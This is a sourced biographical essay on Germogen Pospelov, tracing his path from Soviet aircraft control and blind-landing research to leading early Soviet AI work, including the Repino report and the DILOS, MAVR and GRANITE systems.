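# Germogen Pospelov: from aviation control theory to the leadership of Soviet AI

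## Training, war service and automatic flight control, 1914–1964

Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov (1914–1998) was a Soviet control engineer and air force general who, in the second half of his career, became the chief organizer of artificial intelligence research in the USSR Academy of Sciences. Until he was fifty, he worked on the drives that move aircraft control surfaces and on equipment for landing when the pilot cannot see the runway. His career is a fairly direct example of Soviet AI growing out of control engineering. The fullest account of it, and the only source for several episodes, is Computer Museum's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov*, a commemorative biography that credits him with founding the Soviet school of AI.

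Readers easily confuse Germogen Pospelov with the AI theorist Dmitry Aleksandrovich Pospelov, whose field he later shared. Math-Net.Ru's *Pospelov, Dmitry Aleksandrovich* gives Dmitry's birth date as December 1932, so he was sixteen for most of the year in which Germogen defended his first thesis, on aircraft controls.

Soviet science had two research degrees. The first, candidate of sciences, required a thesis roughly on the scale of a Western PhD. The doctorate required a second, larger body of work, often came much later, and usually opened the way to a professorship. Separately, members of the Academy of Sciences elected new colleagues for life, first as corresponding members and then, in some cases, as full members, called academicians. Pospelov became a candidate in 1949, a doctor in 1956, a corresponding member in 1966 and an academician in 1984.

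Pospelov was born on 25 May 1914 in Orekhovo-Zuyevo, a town east of Moscow. He trained as an electrical engineer for cars, tractors and aircraft at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute and graduated with honors in 1940. According to the Computer Museum, the institute's scientific council recommended that he turn his diploma project into a dissertation, but the war intervened. He served as an engineer in an aviation regiment from 1941 to 1946 and received three military orders for his service. In 1946 he joined the teaching staff of the Zhukovsky Air Force Engineering Academy in Moscow, where he stayed for eighteen years.

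### Self-oscillation in the control of aircraft

Automatic control is the engineering of devices that keep a machine or process at a desired state without a human operator. *Automatic control theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives an aircraft as its first example. Measuring devices and actuators keep the aircraft on the required trajectory, and together they form an automatic pilot. Such devices mostly work by feedback. They measure the output, subtract it from the desired value, and use the difference, called the error, to correct the input. If the nose drops two degrees below the set pitch, the automatic pilot moves the elevator to raise it, and moves the elevator back as the error shrinks.

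A feedback correction takes time to act, and one that acts late can push in the wrong direction. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, it became clear during the nineteenth century that feedback systems were prone to instability, and Routh in England and Hurwitz in Switzerland independently derived a criterion for it. Their criterion applies to linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output. The drive of a real control surface is nonlinear because the motor has a top speed, the linkage has some play, and a relay that switches the motor is either on or off. In an unstable linear system the swings grow without limit, but a nonlinear system can settle into a self-oscillation, a steady swing that continues with no periodic push from outside. The control surface then moves back and forth around its set position, which wears the drive and disturbs the flight.

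Pospelov's 1949 candidate thesis was about removing such oscillations from nonlinear systems that control aircraft "rudders". This is the Computer Museum's translation, and the Russian word was probably *руль*, which also covers elevators and ailerons. The biography does not describe the thesis's methods.

A textbook example, not Pospelov's own method, illustrates the problem. A relay switches a motor to full drive in one direction or the other according to the sign of the error, so its output is +M or −M, with M = 1. The motor turns the control surface at a speed that builds up, through two lags of T₁ = 0.5 s and T₂ = 0.1 s, to K = 2 units per second. Control engineers write this linear part as K/(s(T₁s + 1)(T₂s + 1)), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. When the surface passes its set position, the error changes sign and the relay reverses, but the lags keep the motor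 turning the same way a little longer. The relay then drives the surface back, and it overshoots on the other side.

Harmonic linearization, or the describing-function method, predicts how fast and how wide this swing will be. Csaki's 1967 survey of Soviet control theory, *Beitrag sowjetischer Forscher zur Entwicklung der Regelungstheorie*, credits the method to Krylov and Bogolyubov. It treats the error as a sine wave of amplitude A and keeps only the part of the relay's square-wave output that has the same frequency. This part has amplitude 4M/π, so the relay acts like an amplifier with a gain of 4M/(πA), which falls as the error grows. The oscillation can sustain itself if the signal returns from one trip round the loop with the same size and timing. Subtracting the output from the desired value shifts the wave by half a cycle, so the linear part has to delay it by the other half.

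That happens at a frequency of 1/√(T₁T₂), about 4.5 radians per second, or one full swing every 1.4 seconds. At this frequency the linear part multiplies the amplitude by KT₁T₂/(T₁ + T₂), which is one sixth. The relay must therefore have a gain of 6, which fixes the amplitude at 4MKT₁T₂/(π(T₁ + T₂)), about 0.21. The relay's gain falls as the amplitude rises, so after a disturbance the swing shrinks if it is too wide or grows if it is too narrow, until the system returns to the same oscillation.

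The higher harmonics can usually be discarded, even though a square wave has many of them. Csaki explains that the linear parts of a control system usually act as low-pass filters, which let slow signals through and weaken fast ones. In this example the third harmonic, the largest of those left out, comes back to the relay at less than 3 percent of the size of the main wave.

One way to stop the oscillation is to add a dead zone, a band of small errors within which the relay stays off. If the band extends a distance d on each side of zero, the relay's gain cannot exceed 2M/(πd). Once d is greater than about 0.11, the gain stays below 6, which is too low to sustain the oscillation, but the drive no longer corrects errors smaller than d. Another way is to add to the error a signal proportional to its rate of change, so that the relay reverses before the surface reaches its commanded position.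 If the weight of this signal is more than T₁T₂/(T₁ + T₂), about 0.08 s, the calculation predicts no oscillation and no loss of accuracy. However, this method needs a clean measurement of the rate, and a real relay will still chatter a little because it takes time to switch.

### Landing without sight of the runway

In 1952 Aleksandr Krasovsky, seven years younger than Pospelov, defended a doctoral thesis on single-channel control and measurement, a technique for steering rotating missiles. The Zhukovsky academy offered him a new department, Fundamentals of Automation and Remote Control, and Pospelov became his deputy. This account comes from Буков (2021), *К 100-летию академика Александра Аркадьевича Красовского*. V. N. Bukov, who had published with Krasovsky, wrote the article for the centenary of Krasovsky's birth and drew on a history of the department that he had co-edited. It is a friend's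 account, but its subject is Krasovsky, and it is the best check on the museum biography's version of Pospelov's aviation years. Pospelov later became head of the faculty, and so Krasovsky's superior, and Bukov writes that the two remained friends all their lives.

In the department, Pospelov worked mainly on landing. Куклев (2021), in *Пути создания автоматизированной системы захода на посадку и посадки ЛА*, calls a safe approach and landing the hardest task in aviation from its earliest days, especially at night and in fog. The idea of landing by instruments was familiar long before anyone at the academy had working equipment. Куклев recalls a popular pre-war Soviet film in which a pilot makes a forced landing in fog using a screen on the instrument panel.

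Погосян and Верейкин (2020), in *Системы автоматической посадки летательных аппаратов*, divide the design of an automatic landing system into two problem areas, information (finding where the aircraft is) and control (moving it to where it should be). On the approach, two radio beams from the ground typically mark the path. One gives the line of the runway and the other the glide path, a descent of about three degrees. Receivers on board measure how far the aircraft is to the side of the first and above or below the second. The system also needs the aircraft's pitch, bank and heading. It needs the airspeed too, because a correction with the elevator alone changes speed as well as height.

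An aircraft that followed the glide path all the way down would hit the runway with a vertical speed of three or four meters per second. In the last meters, the system therefore has to measure height above the ground directly, for instance with a radio altimeter, and raise the nose to slow the descent almost to nothing, which pilots call the flare. In a crosswind the aircraft may be flying slightly sideways, so its nose must line up with the runway before the wheels touch. According to a Ukrainian textbook chapter, *Функціонування ПНК на етапах передпосадкового маневрування та посадки*, more than a third of all flight accidents happen between arrival near the airfield and the end of the landing run. The ground is close, and the crew is also busy with the radio, landing gear and flaps.

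Radio beams add a difficulty because they measure an angle rather than a distance. Half a degree off the glide path is about 44 meters at 5 kilometers from the transmitter, but about 4 meters at 500 meters. A controller that applies the same elevator movement for every half degree therefore responds ten times as strongly to each meter of error at 500 meters as at 5 kilometers. A setting that suits the start of the approach can cause oscillation at the end.

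Pospelov's doctoral thesis, which he submitted at the Zhukovsky academy in 1956, covered the theory and practical development of a blind-landing system. The Computer Museum adds, in brackets, that he invented it. Буков does not mention the thesis but does confirm the practical work. From 1954 Pospelov led trials of the department's systems for approach and landing, right down to touchdown, with the academy's own aviation regiment. (Yes, Буков assures his readers, there was such a regiment.)

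In a recollection quoted by Буков, Pospelov said that the aircraft was closing with the glide path too slowly. Krasovsky suggested adding the integral of the deviation to the control law, and once they had done so, "everything fell into place". If the elevator moves only in proportion to the deviation, the command weakens as the deviation shrinks. A steady disturbance, such as a change of trim when the flaps come down, can then balance the command and leave the aircraft flying parallel to the glide path a few meters away from it. The integral is a running total of the deviation, so it keeps growing while the aircraft stays on one side of the path, and the command grows with it until the aircraft is back on the path. Too large an integral term brings back the earlier tendency to oscillate, because the running total lags behind the deviation and so adds lag to the control loop.

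In the anecdote, the head of the department supplied a term of the control law, which suggests that Pospelov was not the sole inventor. Automatic landing was also not a new idea. *Some Recent Developments in Radio-Controlled Flight and Landing* (Watts and Setzer, 1950), a US Civil Aeronautics Administration report, already covered extending automatic approach to touchdown. Pospelov most likely led the design of a particular Soviet system and took it as far as flight trials.

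Буков claims that the trials began the automation of the landing approach for all types of Soviet air force and civil aircraft. But neither he nor the Computer Museum names an aircraft that carried the system, or gives a date of entry into service or a figure for its accuracy. There is no independent evidence that the system in the 1956 thesis went into service, or that Pospelov alone invented it.

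From 1953, alongside full automation, Pospelov and his colleagues worked on director control, in which a computer calculates the correction and displays it to the pilot, typically as a needle to keep centered. The pilot still moves the controls but no longer has to combine several instrument readings mentally. Both modes appear in Net-Film's *Landing of aircraft according to minimum category II* (1980), a Soviet film about landing in poor visibility. In director mode the second pilot flies; in automatic mode the crew has to keep judging the equipment from the instruments and the behavior of the aircraft. The trials of the 1950s plausibly led to the equipment of 1980, but this is a guess.

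In 1958 the Zhukovsky academy published Pospelov's textbook on automating the take-off, short-range navigation and landing of fighters. In the late 1950s he also directed extensive research on automating air traffic control. According to Буков, specialized organizations later based their own designs on this research. On Pospelov's initiative the department also acquired a large simulator, the M-4, which ran a model of an aircraft's motion together with real flight instruments so that engineers could test the instruments on the ground.

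### The theory, and the book with Krasovsky

The Computer Museum credits Pospelov with contributions to both linear and pulse control. It also mentions important results he obtained with Krasovsky, but does not specify which man was responsible for which. In a pulse system, which engineers now usually call a sampled system, the controller receives the error only at separate instants, as a radar measures a target once per antenna sweep.

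A simple illustration shows why control based on intermittent measurements needs its own theory. Suppose that a deviation changes at exactly the rate the controller commands, and that the command is −k times the last measured deviation. With continuous measurement, the deviation dies away for any positive k. With one measurement every T seconds, each deviation is (1 − kT) times the one before it. If kT is between 1 and 2, the deviation changes sign at every step while it shrinks; if kT is above 2, it grows. The longer the interval between measurements, the lower the limit on k. Csaki singles out another Soviet researcher, Tsypkin, in this field, so Pospelov and Krasovsky were probably contributors more than leaders.

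Буков gives more detail about the general theory the two men worked on in the second half of the 1950s with a doctoral researcher, K. K. Belya. They developed new integral estimates, which express the quality of a control process in a single number. A common one is the integral of the squared error over time, which is small if the error dies away quickly and without large swings. They also found a way to solve linear differential equations by power series. The usual method requires finding the roots of the characteristic equation, a polynomial whose degree rises with the number of lags in the system, and this is slow by hand.

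Pospelov also worked on invariance, the design of a system so that some disturbing influence has no effect on the controlled quantity. Csaki describes a Soviet school devoted to it. Krasovsky, Pospelov and Belya studied invariance to changes in the controlled object itself and to its nonlinearities. This matters for aircraft because the same elevator movement has a much stronger effect at high speed than at low speed.

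These results went into *Fundamentals of Automation and Technical Cybernetics*, which the Zhukovsky academy published as a textbook in 1961 and Gosenergoizdat published in 1962. The Computer Museum describes the 1962 volume as a collection of works, but Буков lists both editions as one book by two authors and calls the second a widely known monograph. His references are more exact because they give the publisher of each edition.

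Cybernetics had official backing by then. In April 1959 Aksel Berg, an academician and admiral, had reported on it to the Presidium of the Academy of Sciences; the text is in *История информатики в России* (Российская академия наук, 2003). Berg defined cybernetics as the science of purposeful control of developing processes. He held that the same laws applied to electronic control machines, living organisms and the economy, and he complained that Soviet administrators ran the economy on late and incomplete information, which they processed on wooden abacuses. Technical cybernetics, the term in Krasovsky and Pospelov's title, was one branch of this much wider program.

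Their own methods began with equations describing the object. Pospelov later saw this requirement as the limit of classical control theory, but it was no great obstacle for aircraft, and he continued working on flying machines a little longer. He and Yu. P. Dobrolensky wrote a textbook on the automatic control of guided missiles, which the Zhukovsky academy published in 1963. Pospelov stopped teaching there the following year.

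## From the Air Force to the head of AI research in the Academy, 1964–1977

Pospelov left the Zhukovsky academy in 1964, the year he turned fifty. In 1966 the Academy of Sciences elected him a corresponding member in its department of mechanics and control processes, which suited his specialty, automatic pilots. From 1969 he headed a department at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), one of the country's leading technical universities, and from 1974 a laboratory at the Computing Center of the USSR Academy of Sciences in Moscow.

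Pospelov's biographies name no employer for the years between 1964 and 1969. For the next five years they name only MIPT, where heads of department often had their main job at a research institute. The Computer Museum dates the principles behind his team's planning programs to the beginning of the 1970s and places the programs at the Computing Center. He may well have worked there before 1974, but the museum gives no date for his arrival.

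His share of the 1972 USSR State Prize is just as unclear. According to the museum, the prize went to Pospelov "and his scientific team" for *Technical Cybernetics: Theory of Automatic Control*, a series of engineering monographs published between 1967 and 1969. The museum does not name the other winners or say which volumes he worked on, or whether he wrote or edited them. The prize, still for automatic control, came a year before he took charge of AI research.

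Pospelov became interested in applying cybernetics to the national economy after he retired from the military, according to Kirtchik (2023) in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, a history based largely on the Academy's archives. Many Soviet scientists shared this interest. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Ukraine, wanted a nationwide automated system for managing the economy. Nikita Moiseyev, another academician, promoted the idea of a kind of "economic autopilot". Pospelov had spent years working on automatic pilots for aircraft, and by 1977 he was arguing that their theory did not apply to the economy.

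### Two councils for a disputed subject

In the early 1950s Soviet philosophy journals had attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". That campaign was long over by 1973, but the idea of a thinking machine was still suspect, and Kirtchik finds the same doubt among engineers and mathematicians who were enthusiastic about computers. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass ones and zeros to one another for a few hours according to fixed rules. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a phrase from Portuguese into Russian. None of them had any idea of it, and the organizer concludes that a machine doing the same thing does not think either. (The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the Chinese room, in 1980.)

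A field with "intelligence" in its name therefore needed a respected sponsor. In 1973 the Academy set up a Scientific Council on AI within its Committee on Systems Analysis, and in 1974 Pospelov secured an AI section in the Council for Cybernetics, which Aksel Berg had founded in 1959. Pospelov headed both the AI council and the AI section. Their memberships overlapped considerably and included Glushkov, the Novosibirsk computer scientist Andrei Ershov and Dmitry Okhotsimsky, an aerospace engineer who also worked on walking robots.

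Such councils coordinated research at other institutions. The members kept their posts in Moscow, Kiev and Novosibirsk, so Pospelov probably had to rely on persuasion more than on orders. The two bodies let researchers compare their work and plan projects under the name of AI for the first time. The section ran an open seminar in Moscow for many years, and its activities attracted money and new people. But according to Kirtchik, Soviet AI still had no journals, research centers, university departments or curricula of its own well into the 1980s. In 1975 the whole country had thirty to thirty-five specialists capable of leading an AI project.

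Some strong researchers did not belong to Pospelov's new council or section. They included Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose statistical theory of learning later became famous, and Mark Aizerman's machine learning group, all at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. Work like theirs came under other labels, such as "adaptive systems", and had its own section in the Council for Cybernetics. Members of the AI program often classed even Kaissa, the Soviet world-champion chess program, as operations research, because it searched through combinations of moves and did not imitate a human player.

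### Tbilisi and Repino

The AI section made possible the first Soviet congress devoted entirely to AI, which met in Tbilisi, Georgia, in 1974. Tbilisi also hosted the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in September 1975. The series had begun in Washington in 1969, and according to Dmitry Pospelov's *История искусственного интеллекта до середины 80-х годов*, an insider's history of the field, the odd-numbered conferences met in America and the even-numbered ones elsewhere. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chaired the international committee, whose members included Berg and two of the American founders of AI, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. The conference drew 220 foreign scientists, more than a hundred of them from the United States.

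Kirtchik attributes the turnout to détente and to practical interest on both sides. American and Soviet specialists had been discussing a joint international laboratory since 1973, and in 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks in the United States visiting universities, companies such as IBM and Xerox, and government organizations. A Soviet participant in the Tbilisi conference reported that the American papers were narrow, utilitarian and "without theoretical justification", but effective. Leading Soviet specialists thought their own theory was about as advanced as the Americans', and in places better, but saw that they were behind in funding, training, equipment and applications.

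Pospelov and Donald Michie, professor of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, jointly initiated the next meeting, held in April 1977 in Repino, a seaside resort near Leningrad. The Computer Museum calls it the first Soviet conference on AI, which cannot be right if a Soviet AI congress had met in Tbilisi three years earlier. Kirtchik worked from the Academy's own files and is the more reliable source here. The proceedings, *Machine Intelligence 9* (Hayes, Michie and Mikulich, 1979), give the Repino meeting's official title as the Ninth International Machine Intelligence Workshop. Perhaps the museum's biographer confused the first Soviet meeting in this series with the first Soviet meeting on AI.

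Eleven of the 24 papers in the volume came from Soviet researchers. The Western contributors included McCarthy, Nils Nilsson, Lotfi Zadeh and Roger Schank, all leading figures in the field. Three of Kaissa's programmers contributed a paper on search algorithms, so AI was defined more broadly at Repino than some members of the program preferred to define it. Okhotsimsky and his colleagues described a walking robot. Germogen and Dmitry Pospelov wrote the next paper, "Influence of artificial intelligence methods on the solution of traditional control problems".

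Such contacts became harder soon afterwards. Kirtchik dates the slowdown to the end of the decade and links it to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

### The argument of the Repino report

According to the Computer Museum's summary of the report, the two Pospelovs began with a crisis in the classical theory of automatic control. The theory applied only to objects whose structure and behavior engineers could describe with formulas, such as differential equations. It also required an exact goal and measure of success. An aircraft on the glide path, for example, meets both conditions.

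This is a fair description of the theory, but not everyone thought the theory was in crisis. In *Состояние и перспективы развития теории управления*, A. M. Letov writes that control theory's two main tasks are to find a control program that is certain to bring the system to a preset goal and to find the feedback law that carries out this program. He argues that both tasks remain meaningful for large systems, and gives the example of an agricultural production center that has to supply two cities.

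The classical approach can handle part of such a problem, as a simplified example (not Letov's own) shows. Each of the two cities has a stock of food, which deliveries raise and consumption lowers. The planners first look for the cheapest delivery schedule that keeps both stocks above a safe level. If a stock then falls below plan, they increase deliveries in proportion to the shortfall, which is ordinary feedback.

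Now suppose there is not enough food for both cities and the total shortage is S. The planners divide it into s₁ and s₂ to minimize a₁s₁² + a₂s₂², where the weights a₁ and a₂ reflect how much they care about a shortage in each city. The first city then bears a₂/(a₁ + a₂) of the total. With equal weights it bears half, but if the planners count its shortages three times as heavily as the other city's, it bears a quarter. The formula gives an exact answer for any weights, but choosing them is a political decision that may change next month. Residents who hear of the shortage may also start hoarding, and then consumption depends on the plan itself.

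In the Repino report, the Pospelovs presented both difficulties as fundamental. They argued that hard-to-formalize objects, such as a big city, a large enterprise or an economic district, are active and have a certain "freedom of choice", so no system of equations, however complicated, could describe them, even in the remote future. Nor could anyone formalize their purposes or the criteria for managing them, because these were constantly changing.

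The claim about equations is too strong. A power company can forecast a city's demand for the next day quite well, even though people are free to decide when to switch on the lights, because millions of separate decisions largely average out. A controller doesn't need a complete description, only a prediction good enough for the decision at hand. Where nobody can write the equations, a program can fit a model to measurements. *Review on System Identification, Control, and Optimization Based on Artificial Intelligence* covers such models and reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. Moscow had first-rate specialists in learning from data in 1977, but they were outside Pospelov's council and section.

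The claim about goals is harder to answer. Somebody still has to define success for a program that learns from data, and if the managers of a city disagree about that, more data will not settle it. Kirtchik notes that Dmitry Pospelov regarded systems such as cities as often unique. Trial and error is a poor way to learn to control a unique system like Moscow, because engineers cannot let it fail repeatedly as they can a simulated aircraft.

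The Pospelovs then pointed out that people manage these objects all the same, "better or worse", and that their practical experience gives some hope of using computers. In his 1959 report on cybernetics, Berg had complained that even good Soviet managers had to decide largely by guesswork or from experience and habit, because their information was so poor. He wanted computers to free managers from this dependence on habit, whereas the Pospelovs wanted to put the managers' experience into the computer. The program could also copy the managers' mistakes. If a city keeps running, its managers presumably know something useful, but they don't necessarily manage it well. Some of the credit may belong to residents and enterprises that work around bad decisions.

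The report concluded from the managers' experience that control systems for such objects should work with knowledge and symbols instead of numbers and data. A port dispatcher, for example, may know that a refrigerated ship should not unload until there is room in the cold store. A program can store and apply this rule even though it contains no equation.

Someone first has to get the rule from the dispatcher. Dmitry's history lists the problems this raises, such as how to obtain knowledge by questioning specialists and how to keep it consistent when it comes from different sources. Dispatchers may be unable to state the rules they follow, or two of them may state opposite rules. The program also still needs a formal description, now of what people know about the port instead of how the port behaves. Rules collected this year also reflect this year's priorities, so the problem of changing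 goals remains. The argument is stronger for a program that advises managers than for one that replaces them.

The argument was also convenient for Germogen Pospelov as the head of two young councils. Kirtchik describes Soviet AI as a competitor of systems analysis, operations research and economic cybernetics, which also promised to improve Soviet management, mostly with quantitative models. If equations could not describe cities and enterprises, AI had a field in which those models could not compete. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may help explain why the Pospelovs ruled out equations so absolutely.

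Dmitry had been pursuing the idea since the mid-1960s, and from 1968 he headed his own laboratory at the Computing Center. His method, situational control, describes the current state of a facility such as a seaport through relations between its parts (this ship is at that berth, the cold store is full). It then assigns the description to a class of similar situations and chooses the decision that goes with that class. The system forms many of these classes as it works and draws on what the port's engineers and managers know.

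Dmitry's history suggests that situational control used the representation of knowledge earlier than perhaps any other approach of its time, though Dmitry, who invented it, is not a neutral judge. The approach still has followers. Kulinich (2022), in *Application of semiotic models to decision-making*, uses a related model to support decisions, with a collection of internet texts as its knowledge base. Since Dmitry's work began about ten years before Repino, the report's proposal to work with knowledge probably owes more to him, and its account of the limits of control theory more to Germogen. This is a guess based on their careers, because the museum's summary does not credit their contributions separately.

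## Planning and design systems at the Computing Center

The Repino report proposed putting people's knowledge of cities and factories into computers. The programs that Germogen Pospelov's group built at the Computing Center dealt with a more ordinary problem, the dependence of engineers and planners on programmers. An engineer or planner who needed a calculation had to explain it to a programmer, who wrote the code, ran it and brought back the numbers. If the numbers raised a different question, they started again. According to the Computer Museum, Pospelov later called this a "computer cul-de-sac", in which everyone needed computers but only a few people could work with them efficiently.

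Pospelov divided the history of computing into three partly overlapping stages. In the first, people loaded a program and its data for each job, and the user dealt with the machine only through the programmer. In the second, databases let users hold a dialogue with the machine in a formalized version of their professional language, but they still depended heavily on programmers. In the third, which he thought was just beginning, the computer also stores a model of the user's field, including how its quantities depend on one another. It can then plan a calculation by choosing from program modules it already holds.

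Pospelov used the term "new information technology" for computing in which specialists solve their own problems without a programmer as go-between. He probably first used the phrase in June 1982 at a meeting in Sofia of an international AI working group that he chaired, according to a memoir by Dmitry Pospelov and Vladimir Khoroshevsky. The same year he set out the idea in detail in the Academy's *Vestnik* (Herald), and returned to it in a 1986 essay. His book *Artificial Intelligence: The Basis of New Information Technology* came out in 1988.

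Programmers would still be needed, but instead of writing a program for each user, they and the systems analysts would write modules and collect knowledge for many users to share. This moves the work to the beginning, so it is worthwhile only if enough people bring similar problems before the knowledge goes out of date.

### DILOS, a program between the user and the data

DILOS, the Dialog Information Logical System, is the best documented of the group's systems because its developers took it abroad. *DILOS Reference Manual* (Briabrin, 1976) describes its installation at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East–West research institute near Vienna. Scientists there had built mathematical models as separate programs, which could exchange data only if somebody physically carried it from one to another. Briabrin wanted DILOS to act as an intermediary between users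 and these programs. Its three basic functions were finding stored information, starting application programs and supplying them with data, and controlling the order of steps in solving a problem.

For this, DILOS needed a knowledge base, a store of facts, relations and procedures about a field in a form that a program can use. One object in the manual, CITY, has three properties: population, area and density. Population has a permitted range of 0.2 to 20, and area 10 to 1,000. Density has an instruction to divide population by area, so DILOS can give a city's density even though nobody has typed it in. The entry works much like a frame, a term Marvin Minsky had introduced for a template of a typical object or situation, with slots to be filled in for each case.

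Users could also type requests in near-ordinary language. Senin (1978), in *Natural Language Processor in DILOS System*, explains how the program turned a request for the names of 40-year-old scientists into the command FIND SCIENTISTS AGE /40/: NAME. Its vocabulary linked "old" to the property AGE and identified 40 as a value to match. The program processed the phrase word by word, using a list of the kinds of word that could come next. If a word had two meanings, the program tried one and went back to try the other if the rest of the phrase did not fit. It skipped unknown words at first, then used the list to guess their type if the analysis failed.

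DILOS did all this without analyzing grammar. Senin admitted that this proved only that the areas chosen so far had been "rather narrow and simple". He also thought users would do better to start with a more formal language and move gradually to a natural one. Each combination of database and user needed its own vocabulary, and somebody who understood the system presumably had to prepare it. So users still needed a go-between, though each vocabulary would serve for many questions.

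DILOS was a working program, which Briabrin's team wrote in the programming language LISP for the BESM-6, the standard Soviet scientific computer. During a two-month visit to IIASA, Briabrin moved part of it to the institute's American PDP-11/45. Senin reports only "first testing" in Moscow and at IIASA, with hopeful results, which is far from routine use. In *Adaptive Dialogue* (1982), Briabrin argued that personal computer systems should likewise hold knowledge about the problem area and their particular users.

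The museum says that the Computing Center produced DILOS under Germogen Pospelov's guidance. But Briabrin does not mention Germogen in the preface to the manual, where he thanks Dmitry Pospelov and five other Moscow colleagues. Germogen was probably more a sponsor of DILOS than one of its designers.

### Four classes of system

Pospelov sorted systems with essential features of AI into four classes:

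- Intelligent retrieval systems answer questions, including indirect ones, where an ordinary database only fetches records. DILOS does this in a small way when it works out a density.
- Logical-computing systems assemble a calculation from stored modules after the user describes the problem. The design program MAVR was his group's main example.
- Expert systems hold specialists' knowledge of subjects that are hard to formalize. One might advise a doctor who meets an unfamiliar disease, an example in Dmitry's history of AI.
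- Hybrid systems combine expert and logical-computing systems. For instance, rules collected from experienced engineers could choose a type of refrigeration plant, and equations could then determine its dimensions.

He did not keep strictly to these boundaries. In Sofia he used "logical-computing" for expert systems combined with ordinary calculation and simulation, and in 1983 he described logical-computing systems as a step towards hybrids. According to the memoir, the name did not catch on, but his group was apparently the first to develop the combination. Two of his close colleagues wrote the memoir, so this is not an independent judgment.

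Enn Tyugu's group at the Institute of Cybernetics in Tallinn was also working on the same problem. In the early 1970s it had a first version of PRIZ, a system for building programs from a description of the task. In his history, Dmitry rates PRIZ far ahead of comparable foreign work.

### How MAVR designed a refrigeration plant

MAVR was a program for engineering design, for instance of heating and refrigeration equipment. It had three levels, applied, mathematical and software, each with its own knowledge base. The engineer began on the applied level by describing the object, say a compressor, a turbine and a heat exchanger and the connections between them. The knowledge base held frames with the possible variants of such equipment, their technical characteristics, and charts linking the properties of "operating bodies" to the processes they go through. (This is almost certainly a literal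 translation of *рабочие тела*, which English-speaking engineers call working fluids. In a plant with an air turbine, the fluid is air.)

MAVR used the description and the frames to build a semantic network, a graph whose nodes are concepts or quantities and whose links are the relations between them. The links had no direction yet, so they showed that two things were connected but not which to calculate from the other. MAVR then assembled the mathematical counterparts of the network's parts into a second network, the mathematical model of the plant. The engineer then stated a particular problem, which gave the links a direction from the known quantities to the unknown ones, and MAVR joined the corresponding stored procedures into a working program.

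A simplified air refrigerator, not taken from MAVR, shows the advantage of fixing the direction last. Air enters a turbine at T₁ = 300 K, expands, and leaves at a lower temperature:

T₂ = T₁(1 − 0.85(1 − r^(−0.286)))

Here r is the ratio of the pressures before and after the turbine, and 0.85 is the turbine's efficiency. The cold air then warms up to the temperature of the cold store, T₃ = 253 K, and removes heat at the rate

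Q = mc(T₃ − T₂)

where m is the flow of air and c is its heat capacity, about 1 kJ per kilogram per kelvin. With a flow of 1 kg per second and a pressure ratio of 3, the calculation goes from r to T₂ (231 K) and then to Q (about 22 kW). An engineer who needs 30 kW from the same flow has to go the other way, from Q to T₂ (223 K) and then to r (about 3.5). A conventional program that calculates cooling power from pressure is no help here until a programmer rewrites it. A system that stores the relations separately can put them in either order.

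One way to find the order is to look for a relation with only one unknown, solve it, and repeat until the wanted quantity is known. This fails when units depend on one another in a loop, for example when air leaving the cold store cools the air on its way to the turbine. The program then needs a module that solves several equations together, often by guessing a temperature and correcting the guess. The plant in MAVR's published example had two circuits and may well have contained such loops, but the museum does not explain how MAVR handled them.

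That example, a draft design for a 12-unit refrigeration plant based on an air turbine, is the only published comparison of MAVR with human designers. The museum reports that the design and calculations took 8 hours on a BESM-6, against 1,600 to 3,800 person-hours of traditional work by a team of 12. If the 12 people shared the work evenly and worked at the same time, they would need between 133 and 317 hours, or roughly three to eight working weeks, which is 17 to 40 times as long as the machine took.

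This would still be a large gain, but the 8 hours cover only computer time. They exclude the engineer's time describing the plant and checking the result, and the labor of building the knowledge base. Even if MAVR saved all the person-hours of the traditional method, it would take three to seven such designs to recover every 10,000 hours spent on the knowledge base. The wide range for the human team looks more like an estimate from past projects than the result of a trial on the same plant.

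### Plans for the economy

Pospelov wanted to apply such systems to larger problems than refrigeration. With Valery Irikov he worked on program-goal planning, in which a "program" is a set of state projects with a common goal, not a piece of software. Planners divide the goal into smaller goals, list projects that could serve each one, and look for a set that fits the budget. Pospelov and Irikov published an introduction to the method in 1976, and Kirtchik cites a later book, *Procedures and Algorithms for the Formation of Complex Programs* (1985), which they wrote with Andrey Kurilov.

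An invented example shows why planners have to judge a set of projects as a whole. Suppose the goal is to reduce food spoilage between farm and shop, and the budget is 10. A packing plant costs 5 and saves 4 units of food, and better roads cost 5 and save 3. Cold stores cost 6 but save only 2 on their own, because the food spoils on the way to them. Refrigerated wagons cost 4 but save only 1 on their own, because there is nowhere cold to unload. Planners who rank the projects one at a time choose the packing plant and the roads and save 7, although the stores and wagons together would save 9 for the same money. Ministries that plan separately are likely to make this mistake, since one would build the stores and another the wagons. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible, because 20 projects give about a million sets.

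GRANITE and DISFORP were the group's programs for planning the national economy. The museum gives only the name and purpose of DISFORP. Soviet industry had introduced automated management systems on a large scale since the 1970s, but these worked separately. According to Kirtchik, Pospelov intended GRANITE to link them into a single network, a kind of "distributed artificial intelligence", and to coordinate the planning bodies at a higher level. If a truck factory raised its output plan, for instance, such a network could show at once that the steelworks had no steel to spare. GRANITE was also supposed to have an "intellectual interface" that could use qualitative data and written descriptions as well as figures.

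Soviet managers had good reason to understate what their factories could produce, because high output one year usually brought a higher target the next. A network would have transmitted their figures faster without making them more accurate.

The sources date this work differently. The museum dates the principles behind GRANITE, DISFORP and MAVR to the early 1970s and lists the three systems right after that date. Kirtchik describes GRANITE as a project that Pospelov piloted in the 1980s, and Dmitry's history dates the group's systems for industrial planning and engineering design to the first half of that decade. All three accounts can be right if about ten years passed between the principles and the working programs.

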